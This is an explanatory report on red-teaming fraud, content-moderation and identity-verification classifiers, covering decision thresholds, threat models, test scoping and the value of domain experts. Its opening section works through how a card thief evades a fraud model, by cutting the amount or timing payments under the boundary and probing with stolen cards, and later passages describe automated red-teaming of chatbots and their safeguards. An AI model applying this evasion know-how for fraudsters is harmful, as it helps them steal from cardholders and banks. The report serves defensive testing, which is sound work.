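# Red-teaming high-stakes classifiers with domain experts: fraud detection, content moderation and identity verification

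## What a decision boundary is and why attackers look for it

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as fraud or not fraud, and red-teaming one means looking for inputs that it puts in the wrong class. Banks use classifiers to decide which payments to block, online platforms to decide which posts to remove, and identity services to decide which applicants to accept. Some people profit from wrong decisions and try to cause them. A test team tries to find the inputs that cause these errors before those people do. Its members may be engineers, or domain experts who know the abuse from practice, such as fraud investigators, policy specialists and examiners of identity documents.

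A classifier is high-stakes when its mistakes are numerous or hard to undo and make people lose money, a public voice or access to something they need. Fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area, for example, totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB).

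### Score, threshold and boundary

Most classifiers first compute a score, and a separate rule turns the score into an action. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares these steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The threshold is the score at which the action changes. The library's default thresholds, a probability of 0.5 or a raw score of 0, are conventions, and there is no reason to expect them to suit a bank.

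Take two features of a card payment: x₁, the amount in hundreds of euros, and x₂, the number of payments on the same card in the past hour. A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose a bank scores each card payment as 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 4.5, where x₁ is the amount in hundreds of euros and x₂ is the number of recent payments on the card, and blocks every payment that scores above 0. A €600 payment on a card with two recent payments scores 3 + 2 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the bank blocks it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes, which here is the straight line 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 4.5.

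A thief can cross that line in two ways. Cutting the amount from €600 to €490 lowers the score to −0.05, so the payment goes through, but the thief gives up €110. Waiting until only one earlier payment falls within the hour lowers the score to −0.5, and the thief keeps the whole €600. In general, with a threshold t and the other features fixed, lowering feature i by (s − t)/wᵢ brings an input with score s to the boundary. An attacker therefore does best by changing features that have large weights and can be changed with little loss.

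The bank can respond by lowering the threshold to −1, which moves the line without changing the model. The bank then blocks both altered payments, but also every honest customer's payment that falls between the old line and the new one. Real models use far more features, and their boundaries curve or run in steps, but lowering the threshold involves the same tradeoff.

Attackers look for the boundary because a small change to an input near it can change the classifier's decision. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud that passes as legitimate once its amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. Attackers vary in how much they know and can alter, and few can see the boundary itself, but they can see which payments go through. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi,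 Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a crude approach in which a fraudster with a stock of compromised cards makes many payments, has some of the cards blocked, and learns from the rest which payments the model treats as genuine. The paper expects this to work only against a detector that is behind the state of the art, and adds that real attempts are much more sophisticated.

The exact position of the threshold matters more to an attacker than ordinary testing would suggest. Earlier research on malware detectors found that error rates on unmanipulated files barely depend on it, because most such files score near one extreme or the other. But in the experiments of *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), even a slight shift significantly changed how hard evasion was. A team choosing a threshold from ordinary test data may thus see a range of values that look equally good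 but differ greatly under attack. How far this applies to payments or posts is an open question.

### The two errors and what they cost

Count the harmful class as positive. A false negative is then a harmful input let through, and a false positive is a legitimate input blocked. With TP for true positives (harmful inputs that the system catches), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the two standard measures are:

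precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the system flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other, and PR-AUC is the area under it. A perfect classifier has a PR-AUC of 1. A classifier that ranks payments at random has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraud in the data, so PR-AUC values from data sets with different fraud rates are not comparable. PR-AUC also summarises performance across all possible thresholds, whereas an attacker faces only the one in use.

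The right threshold depends on what each error costs. An example from scikit-learn about bad credit sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and of a false negative at 5. If p is the probability that the case is bad, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p and letting it through an expected cost of 5p, so flagging is cheaper once p exceeds 1/6. (The comment in the example's code gives the ratio of the costs, 1/5, which is slightly too high.)

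In payments, a false negative means stolen money, and a false positive means a legitimate customer's card is declined. The bank sets the threshold but does not always bear the fraud loss. The EBA and ECB found that in 2024 users bore 38% of losses from card fraud and around 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud. A bank that counted only its own losses would set its threshold higher than is good for its customers.

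Content moderation involves a tradeoff between leaving up abuse and removing legitimate speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. According to R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*, Meta said a main reason was that it now required more confidence before removing a post, which amounts to a higher threshold. In Meta's report, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.07% to 0.08%. Meta had also switched off some faulty automated systems, so the higher threshold can't fully explain either change.

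By the third quarter of 2025, Meta claimed precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today, but these figures don't measure recall. A platform can estimate precision by having people label a sample of the posts it removed, but to estimate recall it has to search for harmful posts among those that nobody flagged.

For an identity service, a false negative lets an impostor get an account or a benefit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports that the verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim pandemic unemployment benefits in the second half of 2020. A false positive in those checks kept someone who had lost a job from receiving those benefits.

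### How an attack disappears in the accuracy figure

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 998,000 legitimate payments. Fraudsters then alter half of the frauds the system was catching so that they score below the threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 900 |
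| Frauds missed | 200 | 1,100 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Precision | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.48% | 99.39% |

Missed fraud has grown more than fivefold, while accuracy has fallen by only 0.09 percentage points. A system that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in either column. The one-half is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and a red team has to find out how much fraud an attacker can really move across the decision boundary.

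Real fraud is rarer still, which makes the effect worse. The EBA and ECB put card fraud at 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. At 0.015%, with the same error rates, the attack would lower accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and precision would be under 3% even before the attack. Those rates come from fraud that payment firms reported. The share is presumably higher among attempted payments, which are what a classifier has to sort.

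### Three tests that people confuse

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data. They set aside labelled examples from the same source as the training data and count the classifier's errors on them, often calculating precision and recall as well. In the example above, this test would not have detected the attack, because the held-out data contains the frauds in their old form and the system still catches 90% of those.

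A classifier can be robust to ordinary changes in conditions and still be easy to fool. Ordinary changes don't happen because of the classifier. For example, shoppers behave differently in December, slang changes, and applicants photograph themselves in bad light with cheap phones. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraud systems have to adapt continuously to customers' changing habits.

In adversarial testing, the tester chooses each input based on what happened to the last one. Replaying last year's attacks is useful, but it isn't adversarial testing, because the attacks stay the same when the defence changes. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that new defences need testing against attackers who adapt to them. They cite one research team that got past 13 published defences by tailoring its attacks to each, and an earlier pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated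 inputs.

Tests with and without attacks can also rank two models in opposite orders. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) plots hypothetical accuracy curves for two classifiers against attack strength. The classifier that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the attack grows stronger. A buyer who compares two products only on their accuracy without an attack might therefore pick the one that performs worse under attack.

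### Evasion, poisoning and where the ideas came from

The attacks described so far are evasion, in which the attacker changes an input at the time of decision so that the classifier gets it wrong in the attacker's favour. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data to make the model itself inaccurate. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the main danger in payments, since fraudsters cannot normally reach the training set and would need an enormous number of transactions to shift a model trained on a processor's whole traffic. Their argument depends on the volume of training data, so it is weaker wherever a few users' reports or corrections serve as labels for the next round of training.

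Most accounts trace the term red-teaming to American military exercises of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side; computer security later borrowed it for staged break-ins. Adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to mislead a model, have a separate history. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter. Biggio and Roli add that researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes even earlier. In 2013, two groups independently found that an attacker with access to a model's internals can compute a change that misleads it: Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples". The image-recognition results then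 drew so much attention that many later papers date the field from 2014, a mistake that Biggio and Roli correct.

### The model is one part of the decision

A deployed decision usually combines a model with hand-written rules and human review. The payment company Stripe's documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, describes a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more. It allows those from 65 to 74, but on some plans a business can send them to manual review. Businesses can also add their own rules, and Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives examples such as blocking cards issued abroad or reviewing every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 dollars. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a similar mix of technology and people in moderation at Meta, where experts are in charge of writing the policies and of training and evaluating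 the systems.

An attacker faces the decision boundary of the whole system, and the easiest way across it may not involve the model. European law requires strong customer authentication (typically a password plus a second proof, such as a code on a phone) for many electronic payments, with exemptions. The EBA (2025) reported that new types of fraud often target exempt transactions or manipulate legitimate users into authenticating the payment themselves. In the second type, the login and device are genuine, so a model that checks only those cannot detect the fraud.

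When a classifier sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, there is another boundary between those cases and the ones it decides itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords, which sends the cases it is unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing the changes.

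## Deciding what to test, against which attacker and within which limits

Before attacking a classifier, the team has to decide what to target, which attacker to imitate, what counts as a failure and where the testers must stop. The order matters because each decision narrows the next. For example, a team can't say how many tries an attacker gets until it knows whether the target is a model on a test server or a bank's whole payment process.

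### Choosing the target

The narrowest target is the model alone. Testers feed it feature values and read the scores, and they can run thousands of inputs in a minute and repeat any of them exactly. A thief can't set feature values directly, because the bank computes them from the thief's payments and the card's history. Carminati and colleagues made this point about banking fraud in 2020. Lunghi and colleagues, who summarise that study, add that payments producing a chosen combination of features are generally extremely hard to find and may not exist. Testing the model alone can therefore find failures that nobody could cause, and it misses real failures outside the model, such as a rule that approves small payments whatever their score.

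A team can widen the target from the model alone to the model with its rules. Testers submit raw payments, posts or photographs through the same feature code, model, threshold and rules as in production, and record the resulting action. This excludes most impossible inputs. Cases that the system refers to a person are hard to score, because counting every referral as a catch assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and counting every one as a miss assumes that they never catch anything.

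The widest target includes human review and appeals. An impostor who fails the face check may phone customer service and ask for an exception, and a spammer can appeal the removal of a post. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE (2026), also describes attackers flooding a system with junk data so that analysts waste hours on false detections. Testing the whole process is slow, so a team may get dozens of attempts instead of thousands, and a wrong final decision doesn't show which step caused it. Reviewers who know about the test will probably also look harder than usual.

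For most teams, the model combined with its rules is a sensible main target. Testers can easily look for candidate attacks on the model alone, replay them through the rules, and send a few dozen of those that still work to review and appeal. The team should record the model version, rules version and threshold in use, because a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Writing the threat model

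A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. The usual categories come from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition NIST published in March 2025. It divides attackers' goals into breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. A fraudster who wants a stolen card accepted is attacking integrity and needs a false negative, while someone who wants a shop's honest customers declined is attacking availability and needs false positives. The scope should state the goal more concretely than the taxonomy does. If the goal is "buy phones with stolen cards and resell them" rather than "evade the model", testers can exclude many inputs that would evade the model but earn the attacker nothing.

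The scope should also list what the attacker knows, because the usual labels are too loose to stand alone. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The black-box attacker in Carminati and colleagues' study did not know the detection system or its training data, but did know each card's past payments and had a data set similar to the bank's. That is far more than most people would expect from the term.

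NIST also lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the source code, the labels (often limited) and the inputs at decision time, and the ability to send queries. An outsider attempting evasion can normally only control inputs and send queries. Some attacks need those queries to return the model's score, while others need only the final decision, which is usually all that a fraudster sees.

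The limits on an attacker's queries and budget belong together, because each query to a card-fraud system requires a stolen card. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Suppose a card costs €15 and survives five attempts before the bank blocks it. A thousand queries would then use up 200 cards and cost €3,000 before the main fraud begins. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the system's responses are also unreliable, because investigators may block a card after the system has approved its payment and because the model keeps changing. They add that an attacker with unlimited cards could avoid much of this difficulty by using each card once. When they wrote in 2023, it was an open question how many cards a realistic attacker would have.

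Last, the scope lists the inputs the attacker controls. A card thief chooses the amount and time of a payment, but usually can't see or set the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal. Testers can encode this list as a mutability mask, which stops their software from altering any other input.

### How real attackers behave

Much of the research assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which show how to change the features so that the score moves fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues challenged this assumption in a 2022 position paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. Part of their evidence is the simple image edits in the phishing case, but these all came from pages that the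 detector was unsure about, so the sample would have excluded any optimised attack that the detector confidently took for a genuine page.

NIST describes a similar case in identity fraud. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

Surveys from those years also found a gap between research and practice on the defenders' side. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper, and most said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information that they would rarely have in practice. Attacks reported as real also need scrutiny. *You Don't Need Robust Machine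 Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, mostly from ATLAS, and one recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same for gain.

ATLAS has since become more useful on this point. In 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. The July 2026 release contains these grades:

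| What the attacker does | Grade |
|---|---|
| Alters inputs by hand, with trial and error | Realized |
| Optimises inputs by querying the target | Demonstrated |
| Optimises inputs on a substitute model, then transfers them | Demonstrated |
| Optimises inputs with full access to the target | Demonstrated |
| Floods the system with chaff to waste reviewers' time | Feasible |

This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues argued, though the grades show only whether something has happened, not how often. MITRE also grades the use of ready-made attack software as Realized, but that entry covers generative AI as well as classifiers. Skilled attackers may leave little to record, since someone who tests an attack on an offline copy of the model is hard to detect.

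Other recent work adds less than it seems to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients in a real network intrusion. Its setting is also different, because outsiders can't easily query a network intrusion detector, whereas anyone with a card or an account can query a payment or moderation system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same steps but pick candidate changes at random. If so, gradients mainly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs, and a fraudster who pays for every card has few tries.

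*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is a separate catalogue for payments, describing techniques that fraudsters have used against banks in real incidents. Its seven stages, listed in Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*, run from reconnaissance to monetization, so a team can check whether its imagined attacker ends up with any money. In a foreword, the fraud-intelligence head Dan Stiving writes that criminals probe defences together and scale up as soon as they find an opening, sometimes within hours. The number of attempts allowed in a test should therefore reflect what a group could make, not one thief. The framework includes only techniques whose effects the bank could see, so it omits fraud that nobody noticed.

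All this suggests starting with an attacker who works by trial and error, uses ordinary tools and shares what works. Teams can add a more skilled attacker afterwards. MITRE (2026) now updates ATLAS every month, so the scope should name the release the team used.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

A team that defines failure after seeing the results can explain away almost any bad result. "That payment was only €40" and "a reviewer would have caught it" are reasonable objections, but the team has to decide before the test whether to accept them.

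The definition of failure must specify when the outcome is judged. If the system approves a fraudulent payment at noon and an investigator reverses it at two o'clock, the model has failed, but whether the process has also failed depends on whether the shop has already handed over the goods. The definition must also require the input to be feasible, meaning that it could exist in the real world and still serve the attacker's purpose. Getting a payment approved by cutting it to one cent achieves little for a fraudster, unless the aim is to find out whether the card works.

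Severity should reflect how much the failure is worth to the attacker and how much it harms everyone else. If an attack works on a share p of stolen cards, brings in v each time and costs c per card, it earns pv − c per card on average, so it is profitable when p exceeds c/v. With cards at €15 and goods that resell for €150, the thief breaks even if the attack works on one card in ten, and still makes a profit if the system stops 89% of attempts. This calculation leaves out the harm to the victim, which is no smaller when the thief loses money, and it doesn't work for abuse without a price, such as threats. For such abuse, a team can grade severity by the kind of harm, as MITRE does in distinguishing financial, reputational and societal harm, and harm to individual users.

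The team should also agree on a limit for harm to legitimate users and on what happens if the testers find nothing. Finding nothing in 5,000 attempts is stronger evidence than finding nothing in 50, so the team should specify in the scope how many attempts make the test complete.

### Setting the limits

Testing on a copy of the system is safer than testing in production, but the copy often has old card histories, no live data from outside suppliers and nobody reviewing flagged cases. Production doesn't have these gaps, but a test there can block real customers, move real money and send investigators after fraud that doesn't exist. Test frauds that nobody removes may also shape the next model, because retraining can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, as Lunghi and colleagues note. A reasonable compromise is to look for weaknesses on the copy and then confirm a few in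 production, using accounts that the team owns, capped amounts and a label on every test record.

Testers need written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and other countries have similar laws. A bank's permission does not cover its identity-checking supplier, its cloud host or the card network, each of which may also have to agree. The authorisation should give the dates, accounts and permitted methods, and name a person who can stop the test at any hour.

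Privacy law and card industry rules restrict which data testers can use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company that collected face images to open accounts can't assume that it may also use them to practise attacks. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, prohibits using live card numbers in test environments unless those environments are protected as well as production, and generally forbids storing security codes once a payment has been authorised. Using invented cardholders and paid volunteers avoids most of these problems, but the data is less realistic.

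Some material is illegal to make or hold, even for a test. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and many countries also ban synthetic images of it. A team cannot safely rely on good intentions as a defence. It can still test the surrounding systems, for example by adding the digital fingerprint of a harmless picture to a test blocklist and checking whether altered copies get through. This does not measure how well a classifier recognises new abuse material, and the scope should record that gap. Forged identity papers also need care, because in Britain, for example, it is an offence to possess a false identity document without a reasonable excuse. The rules differ between countries, so a lawyer should approve this part of the scope before anyone gathers material.

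### A completed scope

The bank and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Online card payments up to €1,000: model 4.2, rules of 1 September, block threshold 0.80. Human review for 30 selected cases. |
| Attacker's goal | Buy electronics with stolen card details and resell them. |
| Knowledge | Public documentation and advice from other fraudsters. No scores, code or training data. |
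| Access | Sees only whether a payment is approved, declined or delayed. |
| Tries and money | 100 cards at €15 each, five payments per card, €1,500 in all. |
| Controls | Amount, time, shop, delivery address, device. |
| Does not control | Card history, the shop's fraud rate, the cardholder's phone. |
| Failure | The system approves a fraudulent payment of €50 or more, and nobody reverses it before dispatch. |
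| Severity | High if the method works on more than 10% of fresh cards in a repeat trial. Medium if it works on fewer. Low if it never works again. |
| Harm to customers | None in the search. Stop the live check if it affects any real customer. |
| Place and data | A copy with invented cardholders. Up to ten live payments with the bank's own cards. |
| Not tested | Poisoning, insiders, flooding of the review queue, customers tricked into paying. The head of fraud decides by 1 December who will test these. |
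| Completion | All 500 payments made, or an earlier stop with the reason on record. |
| Authorisation | Head of payments, data protection officer, card processor. Emergency contact on call throughout. |
| Catalogues | ATLAS 2026.07, F3 of April 2026. |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries exceeds this thief's budget, so a tester who finds one has not found a failure under this scope. The bank may still want to know about it, because a gang could carry it out, but it should record the result separately.

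### A target nobody deploys, an attacker nobody faces

The preprint *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) describes an attack on a small neural network for credit scoring, with full access to its parameters and gradients. A one-step attack lowered the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random bad case above a random good one, from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar writes that such attackers "naturally arise" as customers gaming scorecards, fraudsters manipulating transaction summaries or people probing scoring services, but none of these would normally have the gradients. The network is also a stand-in for the models lenders run, and Baviskar notes that finance commonly uses ensembles of decision trees. The drop shows that the network is fragile, but a lender can't use it to estimate how much money a real applicant could extract.

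Teams can also choose the wrong target in more ordinary ways, such as testing last quarter's model or leaving out the rules because they belong to another department. They can also make the attacker too weak, for example by allowing only three tries to fit the schedule. According to Lunghi and colleagues, a bank that underestimates the threat stays open to the next effective attack, while one that overestimates it gives up accuracy for robustness it doesn't need, which leads to false alarms or missed ordinary fraud every day.

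White-box tests are still useful for probing the worst case and evaluating defences, according to NIST. If a thorough white-box search among feasible inputs finds nothing, a weaker attacker will probably find little, provided the search adapted to any defence in place. If the search finds something, the team still has to check whether a thief with 100 cards could have found it too.

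## What domain experts add to the testing

When a search turns up a payment that a bank's model wrongly approves, someone has to decide whether a thief could make that payment and would want to. A fraud investigator can often tell, but an engineer who knows fraud only from data may not be able to. Policy specialists can make similar judgments about posts, and document examiners about passports. Their knowledge helps in at least five ways, though researchers have measured its effect in only some of them.

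### Five contributions

Domain experts know which inputs are feasible. A tester who has never worked at a border might begin by swapping the photograph in a passport. According to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, impostors may once have done this, but modern passports are hard to alter that way, so an impostor may instead use the genuine passport of someone who looks similar. A swapped photograph tests an identity service's document check, but only the face comparison can stop an impostor who carries a genuine passport. A team that tested only swapped photographs could therefore report a strong result without trying the more likely attack.

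Experts also know what an attack costs and earns. Suppose testers find two ways to get stolen cards past a fraud model, and each card costs €15. One method works on 60% of cards but only for purchases that bring the thief €20. The other works on 20% of cards and brings in €400 per purchase. The first has three times the attack success rate, yet it loses the thief €3 per card on average, while the second earns €65. Fraud investigators can supply the figures for this calculation, such as what a stolen phone sells for and how much the person who receives the parcel charges for the risk.

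A changed input counts as evasion only if it is still abuse, and someone also has to judge that. Suppose a tester rewrites a threat until a moderation model allows it. If the final version would frighten nobody, the model was right to allow it. If it mentions the school that the victim's children attend, it may be worse than the original. These judgements affect the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, also compared eight ways of judging whether a language model's output was harmful. The choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. One author provided the human labels but lacked the domain knowledge to check some of the claims in the outputs.

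Domain experts also know about abuse that is missing from the training data. A model learns from cases that someone has already noticed and labelled, but a moderator may have seen a new code word this morning that nobody has labelled yet. Staff at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), quoted in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, warn that a chatbot's safeguards can look robust in English and fail when users change language or script, or use regional slang. A native speaker can quickly write tests for this that an engineer who doesn't speak the language wouldn't know how to write.

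Finally, experts can rank failures by harm. Suppose a moderation model misses 200 posts in a test. Of these, 195 are ordinary insults, and the other five give the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner, in words that seem harmless. A specialist in domestic abuse would want those five posts dealt with the same day because the partner could use them to find her, even though a ranking by number would put the insults first.

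### What engineers and programs do better

Suppose a bank gives the same fraud model to a machine-learning specialist, an automated attack program and a fraud investigator. The specialist notices that the score drops sharply once a customer's account is a year old, and works out which payments this would help get approved. The attack program tries 20,000 combinations overnight and finds that the model approves stolen-card orders for flowers placed before six in the morning. The investigator points out that thieves can't resell flowers, and asks whether the same gap exists for goods they can resell, such as phones.

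A domain expert can tell whether a repair has removed the cause of a failure or only taught the model to recognise the testers' examples, and whether a drop from twelve misses to nine is meaningful. An automated program can run many tests, repeat them exactly, and try inputs that no person would think of. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), none of the untrained participants could get a chatbot to give a reply that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5, while the program succeeded many times.

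One of the program's successes shows why someone should read the results. The program asked the chatbot how to find out whether a cat was a good friend, and the chatbot replied that cats are not sentient and cannot be friends with humans. The classifier gave this reply a toxicity score of 0.987. The reply is wrong about cats, but few people would call it toxic, so the program had probably found a mistake in the classifier. Because this kind of search is designed to raise the classifier's score, it can succeed through the classifier's errors as readily as through the chatbot's. The same reply would be a useful false positive for a team testing the classifier itself, provided that someone noticed it.

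Many newer automated attackers are language models that follow written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found that such instructions often assign the model an expert role but give little information about what that means. A language model's training data presumably includes a lot of published material on fraud, so it starts with far more knowledge than a random search, but that data is less likely to include the cases in an investigator's files. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that human experts have to supply the first examples and principles in any field where an automated tool has no data to start from. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion, and the argument weakens as the models' general knowledge improves.

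### Do experts find more failures?

One way to measure what domain experts add is to give experts and lay testers the same target, instructions and time, and have someone grade the findings without knowing who made them. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people, and listed participant expertise among thirteen ways in which the instructions vary, with requirements ranging from none to a professional licence. In their own simulations, the wording of the instructions changed how often attacks succeeded. But the attackers were programs and expertise stayed fixed, so the simulations could not measure the effect of expertise.

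Their appendix suggests why it is hard to get an answer from past exercises. It lists nine that used domain experts and three that used crowdworkers or the general public, with none in both groups. Comparing results across the groups would mean comparing different targets, tasks and years as well as different people. A direct comparison may exist outside this list.

IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), Singapore's first, brought together 54 experts in fields such as culture and languages from nine Asian countries. They tested four language models for stereotypes about groups in their own countries and, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, produced more than 1,000 successful prompts. Members of the public joined online a month later. The experts found many failures, but measuring how many depended on their expertise would require lay testers to work on the same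 task for the same time.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited another kind of expert, 20 people from groups targeted by stereotypes. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts to draw harmful replies from language models. The study counted 52 (63%) as successes and 14 as ambiguous. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether 20 people from outside those groups would have done worse.

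Lay testers also vary widely. Of the 324 crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. If five investigators beat five members of the public, one gifted person might account for the whole difference. A convincing trial would need a fairly large number of experts, who are hard to recruit. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a red-teaming tool, reports that recruiting experienced practitioners was extremely difficult. It had 11 participants, too few for most of its numerical comparisons.

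The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the make-up of a red team can significantly influence what it finds. A team of experts could find more failures, find different ones, or all look in the same place, so statements like this don't necessarily favour experts, though people sometimes cite them that way.

### Experts as guides for lay testers

Better evidence comes from research on writing difficult test questions for language models. The task resembles red-teaming, because the writer wants a question that people answer correctly and a model gets wrong. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in which crowdworkers wrote multiple-choice questions about short texts. Two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, and a third wrote without this training. After each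 practice round, the writers received feedback and the weakest dropped out. Experts graded the practice questions in one of the trained groups, while crowdworkers did most of the grading in the other.

The researchers then compared people's accuracy on the questions with that of RoBERTa, a language model of the time. A larger gap means the questions are harder for the model than for people.

| Who graded the practice work | Gap on questions with unanimous answers | Gap on all questions checked by ten people | Cost per question |
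|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.0 points | 8.7 points | $1.75 |
| Mostly crowdworkers | 9.7 points | 11.3 points | $5.00 |
| Experts | 13.9 points | 12.2 points | $4.23 |

Expert grading nearly doubled the gap on the questions whose answers nobody disputed, but on all the checked questions it led crowd grading by less than a point. People also answered only 92.8% of the expert-guided questions correctly, against 95.9% for the untrained group's questions, so some of the added difficulty affected people as well as the model. A second, stronger model showed a similar pattern, with a clear benefit on the undisputed questions and none on the full set. Expert grading cost less than crowd grading, even including the experts' own time, because crowd grading required many graders. However, the experts were mostly the paper's authors, and a bank would pay an investigator considerably more than the graduate-student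 rate used in the calculation.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested whether linguists could improve the examples that 99 crowdworkers wrote over five weeks. The workers read a text and wrote sentences that it made definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Between rounds, linguists looked for habits in the workers' writing that a model could exploit. They banned words that gave the answer away and offered small bonuses for less common constructions. Models scored about 5 points lower on examples from the guided groups. But training on those examples did not make models more accurate on other data, and a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists had no measurable effect.

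The linguists were useful partly because they could see what everyone kept repeating. Repetition is a common weakness of lay testing, and *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) notes that inputs written by hand often lack variety in vocabulary, grammar and subject. A red team could copy this arrangement by having one specialist review the work of twenty lay testers every few days and redirect them. But the experts in these trials knew about language and data sets. It is reasonable to guess that a fraud investigator would be equally good at steering others, but neither trial tested this.

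### Trained examiners and untrained eyes

Researchers have compared experts with novices more directly in face matching, which identity services rely on when software refers a case to a person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed participants a real passport photograph and the eight most similar faces that a recognition system had found in the Australian passport database. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say there was none. Each participant completed 180 trials, half of which included a match.

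Seven specialist examiners were correct 69.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people. The 24 passport officers who used the same software in their daily work did about as well as the untrained group, at 48.1%. Years of service did not predict accuracy for either the officers or the examiners. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the right face was present, they missed it about as often as everyone else did.

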